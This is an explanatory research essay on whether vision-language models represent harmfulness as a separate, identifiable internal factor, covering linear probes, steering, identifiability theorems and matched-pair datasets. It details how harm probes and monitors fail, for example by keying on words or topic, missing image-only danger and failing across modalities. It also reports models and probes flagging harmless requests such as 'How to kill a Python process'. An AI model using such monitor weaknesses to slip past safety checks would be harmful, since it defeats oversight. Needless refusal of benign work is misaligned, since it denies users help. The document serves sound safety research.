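# Can harmfulness be identified as a separable factor inside multimodal model representations?

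## What it would mean for harmfulness to be a separate factor

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes in images and text together and produces text. Developers train VLMs to decline or qualify their help when an answer could do harm. Researchers want to know how these models distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones, and in particular whether they represent harmfulness as a separate factor. A factor is an underlying variable, such as topic or image style, that helps determine what an input looks like or how people judge it. A separate harmfulness factor would be the same quantity whether the input concerned explosives or forged prescriptions, and whether it was a sentence or a photograph. A developer could then monitor that one quantity for every kind of input. Without it, a monitor that works on text about weapons may well miss a dangerous photograph.

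The safety of answering "How should I practise running here?" can depend on the accompanying picture. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of practising running, which is harmless on a clean walkway but dangerous near the edge of a cliff. Describing the surroundings in words as well gives four versions of the request.

| | Text only | With an image |
| --- | --- | --- |
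| Harmless | "I am on a paved walkway. How should I practise running here?" | Photo of a walkway, "How should I practise running here?" |
| Harmful | "I am at the edge of a cliff. How should I practise running here?" | Photo of a cliff edge, "How should I practise running here?" |

Write $h$ for the vector of numbers inside the model once it has processed a version. If the model combines factors by simple addition, moving from walkway to cliff should shift $h$ in the same way in both columns:

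$$h(\text{text, cliff}) - h(\text{text, walkway}) \approx h(\text{image, cliff}) - h(\text{image, walkway})$$

This is necessary but not enough, because a model that stored only "there is a cliff" would also satisfy it. Part of the shift must also appear on an unrelated topic, such as between a request for a bomb recipe and a request for a bread recipe. That same part must be absent when someone sends the cliff photo and asks how the rock formed.

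### From pixels to activations

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, describe a VLM as three functions applied in sequence: a vision encoder, a projection module and a language model. The encoder divides the image into small squares and computes a vector for each. The projection module converts these vectors to the size that the language model uses for words. The resulting vectors, called visual tokens, are combined with the words of the prompt in one sequence. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 turns an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 vectors, one per square of 14 by 14 pixels, then averages neighbouring vectors to produce 256 visual tokens.

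Models differ in how they pass image information to the language model. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of image vectors into one visual token and also adds vectors from three depths of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model. New image information therefore enters after the language model has begun processing the text, which complicates any comparison of image and text representations in early layers.

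The language model then treats words and visual tokens alike. Each layer updates a token's vector by adding a contribution from the other tokens (attention) and one from a small network that works on that token alone:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

An activation is the vector $h_\ell$ for one token at one layer. Many studies use the activation at the last prompt token, because attention lets it include information from every earlier token.

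### Reading and changing an activation

A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries,

$$s(h) = w^\top h + b,$$

and outputs "harmful" when $s$ is above zero. Training picks $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples while the model itself stays fixed.

A difference-in-means direction needs no training. It is the average activation of one labelled set minus that of another:

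$$v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{harmful}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{harmless}]$$

The two methods can give different directions from the same data. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes how this happens when a second feature varies in the data and its direction is not at right angles to the target's. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit a probe, tilts $w$ away from the target's direction to cancel the interference. Difference-in-means averages the second feature out if it is equally common in both sets. If it is not, as with cliffs in the four versions above, $v$ also includes some of the second feature's direction.

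Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model runs, and watching the output:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

Ablation removes a direction instead. With $\hat r$ scaled to length one, the formula in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) is

$$h' = h - \hat r\,\hat r^\top h,$$

which leaves the activation with no component along $\hat r$. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat steering as a causal test: if pushing along a direction consistently changes a behaviour, that is evidence that the direction influences it. They add that a single push can move several features at once, so a successful push does not reveal the mechanism.

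### Four tests of separability

"The model represents harmfulness separately" can mean at least four things, here in increasing order of strength.

1. Decodability: a probe can tell harmful from harmless inputs of the kind it saw in training.
2. Transfer: the same probe, with the same $w$ and $b$, works on new topics and in another modality.
3. Selective control: changing the activation along the direction changes the model's judgement of harm (its answer when someone asks whether the input is harmful) and little else.
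4. Identifiability: no rival way of splitting the data into factors explains them equally well, apart from differences stated in advance.

A probe can decode harmfulness from a model's activations even if the model doesn't represent harmfulness itself. Suppose an activation holds just two numbers, $c = 1$ if there is a cliff and $r = 1$ if the user wants to run, with each number 0 otherwise. The probe $s = c + r - 1.5$ is positive only when both are 1, so it labels every cliff case correctly. But the model has computed nothing about harm, because the probe is what combines $c$ and $r$. The probe would wrongly label a request for a bomb recipe "harmless", since $c = r = 0$ for that request.

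Real probes can fail just as badly. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The probe scored 99.4% on data like its training set and 0.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from another source. Moving from text to images causes a different failure. D'Incà and colleagues contrasted refused and accepted text prompts to find a direction. In the smaller Gemma 3 4B, the representations of both safe and unsafe images aligned strongly with this direction, so it was capturing something about being an image.

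A probe that transfers perfectly may still read a quantity that has no effect on the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example that can be adapted to harm. Let $Z$ be 1 for harmful inputs and 0 for harmless ones, on every topic and in every modality, and let the final activation be $Z$ itself. The model scores the answer "harmless" at 0 and the answer "harmful" at $Z - 2$. The second score is always −2 or −1, so the model always answers "harmless", even when a harmless input's activation is swapped for a harmful one's. Setting $Z = 3$, a value no input produces, raises the score for "harmful" to 1 and flips the answer. Steering with a large $\alpha$ can thus produce an effect that the quantity never has in ordinary use.

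Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found a gap of this kind when they probed the language model Llama-2-7B for people's birth years. A plain least-squares probe decoded the year best, with a mean squared error of 0.067 against 0.251 for a probe with a penalty on large weights. They then transferred the component along each probe's direction from one person's activation to another's and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. For the plain probe the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. For the penalised probe, with its penalty chosen to suit this check, it was 7.1. Overfitting surely explains some of the plain probe's advantage in decoding, since the comparison had no held-out data. But the pattern also appeared in a toy network for which the data covered every possible input up to a fixed length, so overfitting cannot fully explain it.

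The condition "and little else" matters as much as the control. If we add a "cliff" direction to the walkway version, the model may well start warning about danger, but it may also describe a cliff when asked about the scene. In that case, its judgement of harm has changed only because its account of the facts has changed.

Even if steering along a direction selectively controls harmfulness, other directions may work equally well. Adding a small multiple $\alpha$ of a direction $v$ to an activation changes the model's output scores by roughly $\alpha J v$, where $J$ is the matrix of the scores' sensitivities to each entry of the activation. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) point out in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that adding to $v$ any vector $v_0$ with $J v_0 = 0$ leaves this change the same. If the output depends only on the first of two entries,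 the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 5)$ have identical effects although they lie 79 degrees apart. Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested five traits, including formality and truthfulness but not harm. Two methods of extracting a direction gave vectors that were often close to perpendicular, and in one case largely opposite, yet their effects differed only slightly. Weak steering would produce the same result, so the algebra is a better argument than the experiments.

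A more important alternative for harm is that a model could have a separate direction for each type of harm. Zhou and colleagues sort dangerous situations into physical harm, property damage, offensive behaviour and illegal activities. If a model had one direction for each, the sum of the four would work as a probe on every topic, and shifting the model's representations along that sum would make it rate inputs as more harmful on every topic. Those results therefore would not distinguish one harm factor from four narrower ones.

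Identifiability rules such rivals out, up to ambiguities that nobody can remove. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, define a one-dimensional concept as a linear function of hidden variables, so that each input $x$ has a value $s(x)$ on it. The concept is identifiable if every other model that generates the same data gives values of the form

$$\tilde s(x) = \lambda\, s(x) + k, \qquad \lambda \neq 0.$$

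Rival models may then differ only in the zero point, unit and sign of a harm score. Whether anything about harm meets this standard depends on assumptions stated in theorems.

### Topic, vocabulary, refusal and harmful output

In most datasets, harmfulness correlates with other features, such as topic and alarming vocabulary, and a direction can easily capture one of those instead. The geology question about the cliff showed the problem with topic. For vocabulary, an example is "How to kill a Python process", an innocent question about software. Wang and colleagues report that probes flagged 40 to 80% of harmless prompts of this type. VLMs make the same mistake. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) traces one wrong verdict by LLaVA-1.5-7B to the words "kill", "I" and "you", which got most of the model's attention, while the image that made the remark harmless got little. The cliff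 request is the opposite case, because it is harmful but contains no alarming words.

Harmfulness is a property of the input, while refusal is one way the model can respond. The two can also differ inside the model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports cases where a model refuses instructions that its own activations group with harmless ones. Refusal is often the wrong response to a harmful input. In *Guarding with Judgment*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) label requests with four actions: allow, warn, review and refuse. A good assistant would warn the runner on the cliff and suggest somewhere else, so a researcher who compares refused inputs with answered ones would count this harmful request as answered.

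Producing harmful output is different again. He et al. judge a candidate answer by its own content, so they label a safe refusal of a harmful request "allow". In their opening example, a user sends a picture full of flames and smoke and asks where the elevator is. The user means no harm, but an answer that gives directions to the elevator would be dangerous.

| Case | Alarming words | Harmful to answer as asked | Refusal | Harmful output |
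| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cliff photo; the model suggests sprint drills | no | yes | no | yes |
| Cliff photo; the model warns the user | no | yes | no | no |
| "How to kill a Python process"; the model declines | yes | no | yes | no |
| Request for a bomb recipe; the model declines | yes | yes | yes | no |

No method can separate the first three columns using a dataset that contains only ordinary harmless questions and cases like the last row.

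### A judgement about other factors

The usual theory of hidden factors deals with a different sort of variable from harmfulness. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) describe the standard picture as a two-step process in which factors such as the content and position of objects are sampled first, and the image is then generated from them. Position and lighting fit this well. For example, moving a lamp changes the pixels but not the objects.

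Harmfulness has no such handle. It is closer to a verdict that someone computes from other things:

$$\text{harm} = g(\text{image}, \text{request}, \text{intent}, \text{rules})$$

He et al. annotate these ingredients separately, along with the risk that arises only from the combination of image and request. Nobody can change how harmful an input is without changing one of them. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar et al. (2025) come as close as seems possible to changing harmfulness alone. They edit an unsafe image just enough to make it comply with a written policy, but the edit always removes something in particular, such as a weapon or blood, so the two images differ in that content as well as in harmfulness. Harmfulness can also change while the image stays the same. A photo of a surgical wound might break the rules of a children's website and satisfy those of a medical school.

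Some of the facts that determine harm may be missing from the input. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) presents a benchmark in which the safety of an answer depends on a profile of twelve facts about the user, all hidden from the model. Harm that depends on such facts can't be read from the model's activations, because the model never received them. People also judge harm differently. Before adjudication, the annotators in He and colleagues' project agreed on the right action in about 86% of cases, which is respectable for this kind of judgement but would be low for a physical property such as the position of a lamp.

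None of this prevents harmfulness from being a factor inside a model. Rajendran and colleagues' definition of a concept does not require the hidden variables to be the true causes of the data. A VLM could compute the verdict from the ingredients and keep the result along one direction, much as it might keep the sum of two numbers it has just added. What harmfulness cannot have is independence. Locatello and colleagues' analysis, like much of the formal work on recovering hidden factors, starts from factors that vary independently of one another,

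$$p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i),$$

and a verdict that follows from the image, the request, the intent and the rules cannot vary independently of all four.

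## What identifiability theorems guarantee without labels

Identifiability theorems concern whether data alone determine the factors behind them. In the standard setting, a vector of hidden factors $z$ produces each observation $x$ through an unknown function,

$$x = f(z),$$

and a learner sees many examples of $x$ but never $z$ or $f$. Nobody supplies labels such as "harmful". If two different choices of $f$ and $z$ would produce exactly the same data, no algorithm can choose between them, however many examples it receives.

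The oldest results come from independent component analysis, the study of how to recover factors that vary independently. If $f$ is linear and the factors are not Gaussian, the data determine them up to order and scale. But pixels do not depend linearly on what a photo shows, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that recovery is impossible for nonlinear $f$ without further assumptions. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) sharpened this result.

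### Rotated factors

An example with two factors shows the problem. Let $z_1$ be a score for topic and $z_2$ a score for harm, and suppose that they are independent and that both follow the standard normal distribution. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The joint density of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is proportional to $e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$, so it depends only on a point's distance from the origin. Rotation does not change that distance, so the rotated scores $\hat z$ are also independent and standard normal. A function $\hat f$ that first rotates $\hat z$ back to $z$ and then applies $f$ produces the same images as $f$, with the same frequencies.

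In the original account, one variable controls topic and another controls harm. In the rotated account, raising harm by 1 at a fixed topic raises both $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$ by 0.71, so neither variable represents harm alone. An algorithm that outputs $z$ recovers the true factors if $f$ generated the data but not if $\hat f$ did, and the data are identical in both cases.

Locatello and colleagues proved that this happens for any set of two or more independent factors, Gaussian or not. Infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the distribution of the factors unchanged while making every new factor depend on every old one. For factors that are uniform between 0 and 1, a rotation alone doesn't work, but there is a simple way round this. Let $\Phi$ be the function that gives, for any number, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. Then

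$$T(z) = \Phi\big(R\,\Phi^{-1}(z)\big)$$

converts each uniform factor to a normal one, applies the rotation $R$, and converts the results back to uniform factors.

The theorem assumes that the factors are independent. Harmfulness is not independent of other factors, but that does not make it easier to identify, because dropping the assumption leaves more candidate explanations. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for dependent factors.

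An assumption about the form of $f$ or of the factors can help. *Beyond ICA* (2026) derives an identifiability result for factors drawn from a mixture of Gaussians and a function $f$ that is piecewise affine, meaning linear plus a constant within each of several regions. The result also requires conditions that exclude symmetries. Such conditions seem hard to check when the factor is harm in ordinary photographs.

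Standard training methods also don't seem to bring in the right assumptions by luck. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven simple image datasets, using six methods designed to separate factors. The random seed and the strength of the methods' penalties mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. The models were small, so the experiment is weak evidence about VLMs, but the factors, such as an object's shape and position, were also much simpler than harm.

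### Two views of one scene

Pairs of observations carry more information than single ones. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, studied pairs that consist of an image and an altered copy, such as a crop or a recoloured version. They divide the factors into content $c$, which is the same in both, and style $s$, which may differ:

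$$x = f(c, s), \qquad \tilde x = f(c, \tilde s).$$

A random subset of the style factors changes in each pair of images, and every style factor must have some chance of changing. The factors may depend on one another, and content may influence style, which is an advantage for a quantity like harm. Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that, under these assumptions, an encoder recovers the content factors as a group if training makes it give both images in a pair the same representation and spread the representations of different images as widely as possible.

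The pairing alone determines what counts as "content", so the term can be misleading. If the crops often cut out a knife, the knife counts as style, however important it is for safety.

In practice, an encoder can also lose a factor that counts as content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained encoders on rendered scenes with seven classes of object. When small crops were the only alteration, a classifier could predict the object's class from the representation just 14% of the time, which is chance, but it could predict the background colour perfectly. When the researchers also distorted the colours, accuracy for the class rose to 100%, so the crops had evidently left enough information about it. The first encoder could match images by background colour, so it seems not to have needed the class. Harm is usually subtler than a background colour and could easily be lost in the same way.

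### Images and captions

Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, extended the analysis to pairs from two modalities, each with its own function:

$$x_1 = f_1(c, s, m_1), \qquad x_2 = f_2(c, \tilde s, m_2).$$

Their test dataset of rendered scenes with written descriptions illustrates the four groups of factors.

| Symbol | Relation to the pair | Example from the dataset |
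| --- | --- | --- |
| $c$ | identical in image and text | the object's shape and position |
| $s$ | in both, but sometimes altered | the object's colour, which the text names imprecisely |
| $m_1$ | image only | the object's rotation, the lighting, the background colour |
| $m_2$ | text only | the phrasing |

The theorem assumes that both functions are smooth and invertible, so that each image and each text fully determines its own factors. It also assumes that the modality-specific factors $m_1$ and $m_2$ are independent of everything else, and that every style factor has some chance of changing between image and text. The researcher must know the number of content factors, $n_c$. All factors must be continuous, with a positive probability density almost everywhere.

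If harm follows exactly from the weapon, the victim and the setting, then most combinations of those three with a harm score never occur. The density is zero there, which violates the last assumption. The model must therefore treat harm as a function of those three factors rather than as another content factor alongside them.

The training method is contrastive learning, which OpenAI used for its image-text model CLIP. An image encoder $g_1$ and a text encoder $g_2$ turn a batch of $K$ pairs into vectors. For each image $i$, training lowers

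$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(g_1(x_1^i), g_2(x_2^i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\big(\text{sim}(g_1(x_1^i), g_2(x_2^j))/\tau\big)},$$

where sim measures similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is small when the image is much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The theorem replaces it with an idealised loss for unlimited data:

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E\,\lVert g_1(x_1) - g_2(x_2)\rVert - \tfrac12\big[H(g_1(x_1)) + H(g_2(x_2))\big].$$

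The first term is the average distance between an image's vector and its caption's vector. $H$ is the entropy, a measure of spread. The encoders output vectors with $n_c$ entries, each between 0 and 1, so the entropy is at most zero, and only the uniform distribution reaches zero. The lowest possible loss is therefore zero, which requires each image's vector to equal its caption's vector and the vectors to be uniformly distributed.

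Encoders block-identify the content if their output is

$$\hat c = \psi(c)$$

for some invertible function $\psi$. The output then contains everything about the content and nothing about the other factors, but $\psi$ may mix the content factors together in any way. Daunhawer and colleagues' theorem is that smooth encoders with the lowest possible loss block-identify the content.

The proof has three steps. First, some encoders reach zero loss by undoing $f_1$ and $f_2$, keeping only $c$, and stretching it until it is uniform. Any other encoders with the lowest loss must therefore match every image with its caption exactly. Second, if the image encoder's output depended on the lighting, changing the lighting but not the caption would move the image's vector and leave the caption's in place, so the two would no longer match. The argument for style is similar, since style sometimes differs within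 a pair. The output can thus depend only on $c$. Third, the function of $c$ must be invertible because the outputs are spread evenly.

### A gap in the proof

The third step does not hold in general. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, constructed a counterexample with two content factors, both uniform between 0 and 1. Their function wraps the unit square over itself $k$ times. The output is still uniform, but $(c_1, c_2)$ and $(c_1, c_2 + 1/k)$ have the same representation.

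Let $k = 2$ and suppose that an input is harmful whenever $c_2$ exceeds one half. Each harmful input then has exactly the same representation as a harmless one, so no probe could do better than chance, even though the loss is still zero.

The second step of the proof still holds, so the representation still depends only on content, but it now recovers content only locally. Around almost every point, a small change in content changes the representation, but distant points may have the same representation. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' result for ordinary, non-invertible encoders relies on the same step. Cai and colleagues give extra conditions on $\psi$ that would restore the full result. They also note that the idealised loss and the loss used in practice may have different minimisers.

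This counterexample is contrived, and encoders do much better in simulations. Daunhawer and colleagues trained encoders on artificial data, then measured how well a nonlinear regression could predict each group of factors from the representation ($R^2$, the share of variation predicted, where 1 is perfect). In the runs below, each style factor had a 75% chance of changing.

| Dependence among the factors | Content | Style | Modality-specific |
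| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Correlations within each group | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Content influences style | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

The high scores for style are mostly consistent with the theorem, because style can be predicted from content when content influences it. To check this, Daunhawer and colleagues broke the link by shuffling content among examples before generating the test data. In the case where content influences style, the score for style fell to 0.03, while the new content remained predictable at 0.98. With correlations within groups, some style remained predictable after the shuffle, because correlated content takes up less of the available space.

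The same check could reveal whether a harm probe is only reading topic.

Discrete factors are harder to separate. In the dataset of rendered scenes, a classifier could predict which of five phrasings a description used from the text representation with 48 to 80% accuracy, even though phrasing is specific to text. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete, but their simulations suggest that the cause is discrete content. In those simulations, discrete style and modality-specific factors could be predicted only at chance when the content was continuous, but the representations encoded substantial style information when the content was discrete and had few classes. The content in the rendered scenes (shape and position) was also discrete. The effect probably occurs because a few values can't fill a continuous space evenly, so encoders can lower the loss by using other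 factors to spread their outputs.

Many of the factors that make content harmful are also discrete, such as whether a weapon is present. The representations in these simulations always encoded content well, so the risk is that other information will mix into the representation rather than that information about harm will be lost.

### Harm that both image and caption show

What the theorem implies for harm depends on where harm's ingredients sit among $c$, $m_1$ and $m_2$. The most favourable case is a photo of a bomb with the caption "a homemade bomb". Harm is then a function of the shared content, $\text{harm} = t(c)$. If $\psi$ is invertible, the representation preserves it, because

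$$\text{harm} = t\big(\psi^{-1}(\hat c)\big).$$

But the theorem doesn't guarantee that harm has a separate place within $\hat c$. Suppose that $c_1$ is topic and $c_2$ is the amount of danger shown, that they are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that the encoders output exactly $(c_1, c_2)$. Applying the map $T$ from the earlier example to the outputs of both encoders leaves both terms of the loss at zero, because an image and its caption still have the same vector and the outputs are still uniform. Rotating the outputs by 45 degrees would not work, because it would push the corners of the square outside the permitted range and the result would not be uniform.

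The new outputs mix the two factors thoroughly:

| Topic and danger | Output after $T$ |
| --- | --- |
| (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.50, 0.84) | (0.76, 0.76) |
| (0.84, 0.50) | (0.76, 0.24) |

The first output rises from 0.50 to 0.76 whether the danger increases or the topic changes, so someone monitoring it could not tell which had happened.

A probe trained on labels might still recover harmfulness from this mixture, but the theorem also allows mixtures from which no linear probe could recover it. One such mixture replaces the fixed rotation $R$ with one that turns each point around the origin by an angle proportional to its squared distance from the origin. This also leaves the normal distribution unchanged, so the loss stays at zero. But the straight boundary between harmful and harmless inputs becomes a spiral, so no straight line can separate the two sides.

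Trained encoders seem to represent content more linearly than the theorem guarantees. Von Kügelgen and colleagues predicted content from the representations in their simulations using linear regression, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, and Cai and colleagues report similar results. These results are encouraging for linear probes, but they come from small simulations and the theorem doesn't explain them.

*SplitJEPA* (2026) gives a stronger theorem for a model that learns by prediction, without reconstructing its input, and separates factors that stay constant from factors that vary. Under the theorem's assumptions, the learned representation of each group equals the true factors up to a rotation or reflection within the group, which rules out spirals. If harm were a linear function of the factors in one group, some linear probe would read it perfectly. But the theorem does not distinguish one direction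 within the group from another, so only labels could show which one was harm.

### Harm that only one of them shows

Suppose a photo shows a pistol on a desk and the caption is "My new desk". If captions never mention such pistols, the pistol belongs to $m_1$. By the second step of the proof, neither encoder's output depends on it. Similarly, a violent intention that appears only in the text belongs to $m_2$.

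Cai and colleagues model captions that can omit some factors and randomly alter others. For instance, a caption might describe a large black cat as "a red cat", which omits the size and alters the colour. They prove that encoders with the lowest idealised loss depend only on the factors that captions include and never alter. More data does not change this if people write captions in the same way.

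In one simulation with ten factors, the captions omitted two and sometimes altered two others. When the factors were independent, the representation predicted these four with an $R^2$ of at most 0.01 and the other six with at least 0.95. When the factors were correlated, the scores for the four rose to between 0.53 and 0.68. The encoder had no more access to the four than before, but it could pick up factors correlated with them. Likewise, a probe might detect pistols that captions never mention by recognizing the kind of room where pistols tend to appear, and it would then miss a pistol in an unusual room.

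Real captions are less consistent than those in this model. Cai and colleagues counted how often captions in LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web, mention each of 146 visual concepts. On average, a concept in the "object" group appeared in 1.63% of captions and a colour in 2.16%, but a concept in the "stereotypes" group appeared in only 0.0003%. Two CLIP-style models trained on this dataset recognised animals and objects better than emotions or traits that people infer from appearance. This may be partly because captions mention them less often, but emotions are also harder to see, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

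Harm was not one of the groups in that count. Captions probably name a knife far more often than they call a scene dangerous. That is enough for the theorem, because harm is available as long as the captions include its ingredients. Ingredients that people rarely write down, such as a child's fear, are a bigger concern.

A factor that captions mention only some of the time behaves like style, so under the theorem the encoders should exclude it. In experiments, they sometimes include it. Using a version of the rendered scenes with independent factors, Daunhawer and colleagues found that the encoders began to include the object's colour once their output had more than four entries. CLIP's output has hundreds, so it may well include many factors that captions mention irregularly.

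Adding modalities can also recover missing factors. *Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities* (2026) contains a block-identifiability theorem for data in which each modality is paired with several others. No single partner has to reveal all the shared factors, as long as the partners together cover every direction of the shared block. For example, a video's captions might describe only the setting, while its soundtrack contains a threat. Pairing the video with both could recover the threat, which captions alone would miss.

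### Harm that depends on both unshared parts

The photo of a cliff edge with the question "How should I practise running here?" is harder. The photo contains no running and the question contains no cliff. Suppose that developers trained the two encoders on pairs of exactly this kind, photos with questions that don't describe them. The cliff would belong to $m_1$ and the running to $m_2$, and harm would be a function of both:

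$$\text{harm} = t(m_1, m_2).$$

Since neither part would reach the encoders' outputs, nobody could compute the harm from them.

Developers usually train on captions instead, which helps. Captions of cliff photos often mention cliffs, and captions of photos of runners mention running, so the image encoder can represent the cliff and the text encoder can represent the running. But the cliff and the running are then represented in two separate vectors, and neither vector encodes whether the combination is harmful.

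In the extreme case, each vector alone may be useless for predicting harmfulness. Suppose the image gives a number $a$ and the text a number $b$, independent of each other and equally likely to be positive or negative. If the combination is harmful exactly when $ab$ is positive, a probe on either vector alone will be right half the time, but multiplying the two numbers gives the right answer every time. Contrastive training only compares the two vectors and never combines them, so the theorem has no bearing on whether a model computes such a product. In a VLM, the language model has to combine the image and text information.

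### Models that predict the next token

The contrastive theorems thus do not fully cover most VLMs. LLaVA-1.5, for example, takes its image vectors from CLIP but passes them to a language model trained to predict the next token. It also uses one vector for each square of the image, taken from a layer before the encoder's last, while the contrastive loss applies to a single vector for the whole image. The pistol that the theorem excludes from that single vector could still remain in the vectors the language model receives.

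A different group of theorems covers next-token prediction. A language model turns its final activation $h(x)$ into probabilities by comparing it with a vector $e_y$ for each possible next token $y$:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(h(x)^\top e_y\big).$$

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, studied what two such models have in common if they give the same probabilities after every input. Suppose that their activations have the same length, and that one model's activations, and also the differences between its token vectors, span the whole space. Then an invertible matrix $M$ links the two models:

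$$h(x) = M\,\tilde h(x).$$

This linear relation is much more restrictive than the arbitrary function $\psi$ in the contrastive theorem. A probe with weights $w$ on the first model gives the same scores as a probe with weights $M^\top w$ on the second, so if harm is linearly readable in one model, it is linearly readable in the other.

Angles between directions are not so stable. Suppose that the second model has a topic direction $(1, 0)$ and a harm direction $(0, 1)$, which are perpendicular. With

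$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

the corresponding directions in the first model are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, only 45 degrees apart. The two models behave identically. A researcher who finds that harm is perpendicular to topic has therefore found something about one model's internal coordinates, which its predictions do not determine.

Marconato and colleagues also consider whether a linear function of a model's activation for a text can reproduce the model's yes-or-no probabilities when the text is followed by a question such as "Is the text written in English?" The same property could be defined for the question "Is this request harmful?" Under suitable conditions, either all models with the same predictions have this property or none do, but the theorem doesn't determine which.

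If the activations or token vectors do not span the whole space, the match holds only within the part of the space that affects the predictions. Outside that part, two models with identical behaviour can differ arbitrarily. A probe might detect harmfulness there in one model, but that would not be evidence about the other.

Real models meet these conditions only roughly. No two separately trained models give exactly the same probabilities, and the theorem requires a common vocabulary. It covers only the final activation, not the middle layers. Marconato and colleagues wrote about text, but the algebra places no restriction on $x$, so the theorem should also apply to prompts that contain images.

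Their theorem compares models with one another and makes no assumption about hidden factors. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, do assume them. In their account, a set of discrete concepts generates the text, and the final activation of a well-trained language model is approximately

$$h(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b.$$

The list in brackets has one entry for each combination of concept values. With two topics and a harm concept that is either on or off, it has four entries, one for the harmful and one for the harmless version of each topic. The matrix $A$ mixes these entries into the activation.

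The result requires, among other things, that the text almost completely determines the concepts, which is doubtful whenever harm depends on an intention the user doesn't reveal. Also, even someone who knew $A$ couldn't invert it to recover all the probabilities, because twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, while an activation typically has a few thousand entries.

Nobody knows $A$, and next-token prediction doesn't identify which part of it corresponds to harm. To find that part, a researcher needs inputs known to differ in harm.

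## What labels and matched pairs add

Labels rule out many of the rival explanations that unlabelled data allow. If every input comes with its true harm score and one hidden variable has to match that score, the rotated account of topic and harm fails, because neither of its variables equals the score. But a variable that matches may still affect other things.

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) distinguish two properties that a learned variable needs to isolate a factor such as harm in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*. The variable is consistent with harm if harm stays the same whenever the variable does, even when other variables change. It is restricted to harm if changing it alone changes only harm. Labels guarantee that the variable is consistent with harm, but not that it is restricted to harm.

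For example, suppose harm, topic and image style are independent standard normal factors. A rival model has the same harm variable, but it produces topic and style by rotating its other two variables through an angle proportional to the harm score. Rotation leaves the normal distribution unchanged, so the rival produces exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels. But raising its harm variable also changes the topic and style.

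Pairs of inputs that share topic and style can supply the missing property. Training on them makes the variables for topic and style consistent with those factors, and Shu and colleagues show that this is equivalent to restricting the remaining variable to harm. Together, harm labels and these pairs therefore isolate harm, provided that each input fully determines its factors. This is the theoretical case for matched pairs, which differ in harmfulness and, as far as possible, in nothing else.

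### Datasets filtered by a concept

Rajendran and colleagues need no score for each input, only a sufficiently varied set of datasets. They start with a base collection whose hidden variables $z$ have some density $p(z)$. An unknown function turns $z$ into an input. The function must be one-to-one and differentiable but can otherwise be arbitrarily complicated. As before, a concept is a linear score, $s = w^\top z$. To build a concept dataset, a collector adds Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each input's score and keeps the inputs for which the result equals a chosen value $b$:

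$$p_b(z) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(s-b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\,p(z).$$

Comparing two such datasets, one for $b_1$ and one for $b_2$, shows why recovery works:

$$\log\frac{p_{b_1}(z)}{p_{b_2}(z)} = \frac{b_1-b_2}{\sigma^2}\,s + \text{constant}.$$

The base density cancels in the log ratio of the two datasets' densities, along with everything it contains about topics or lighting. The best possible classifier for the two datasets computes this log ratio, so it recovers $s$ up to its unit, sign and zero point.

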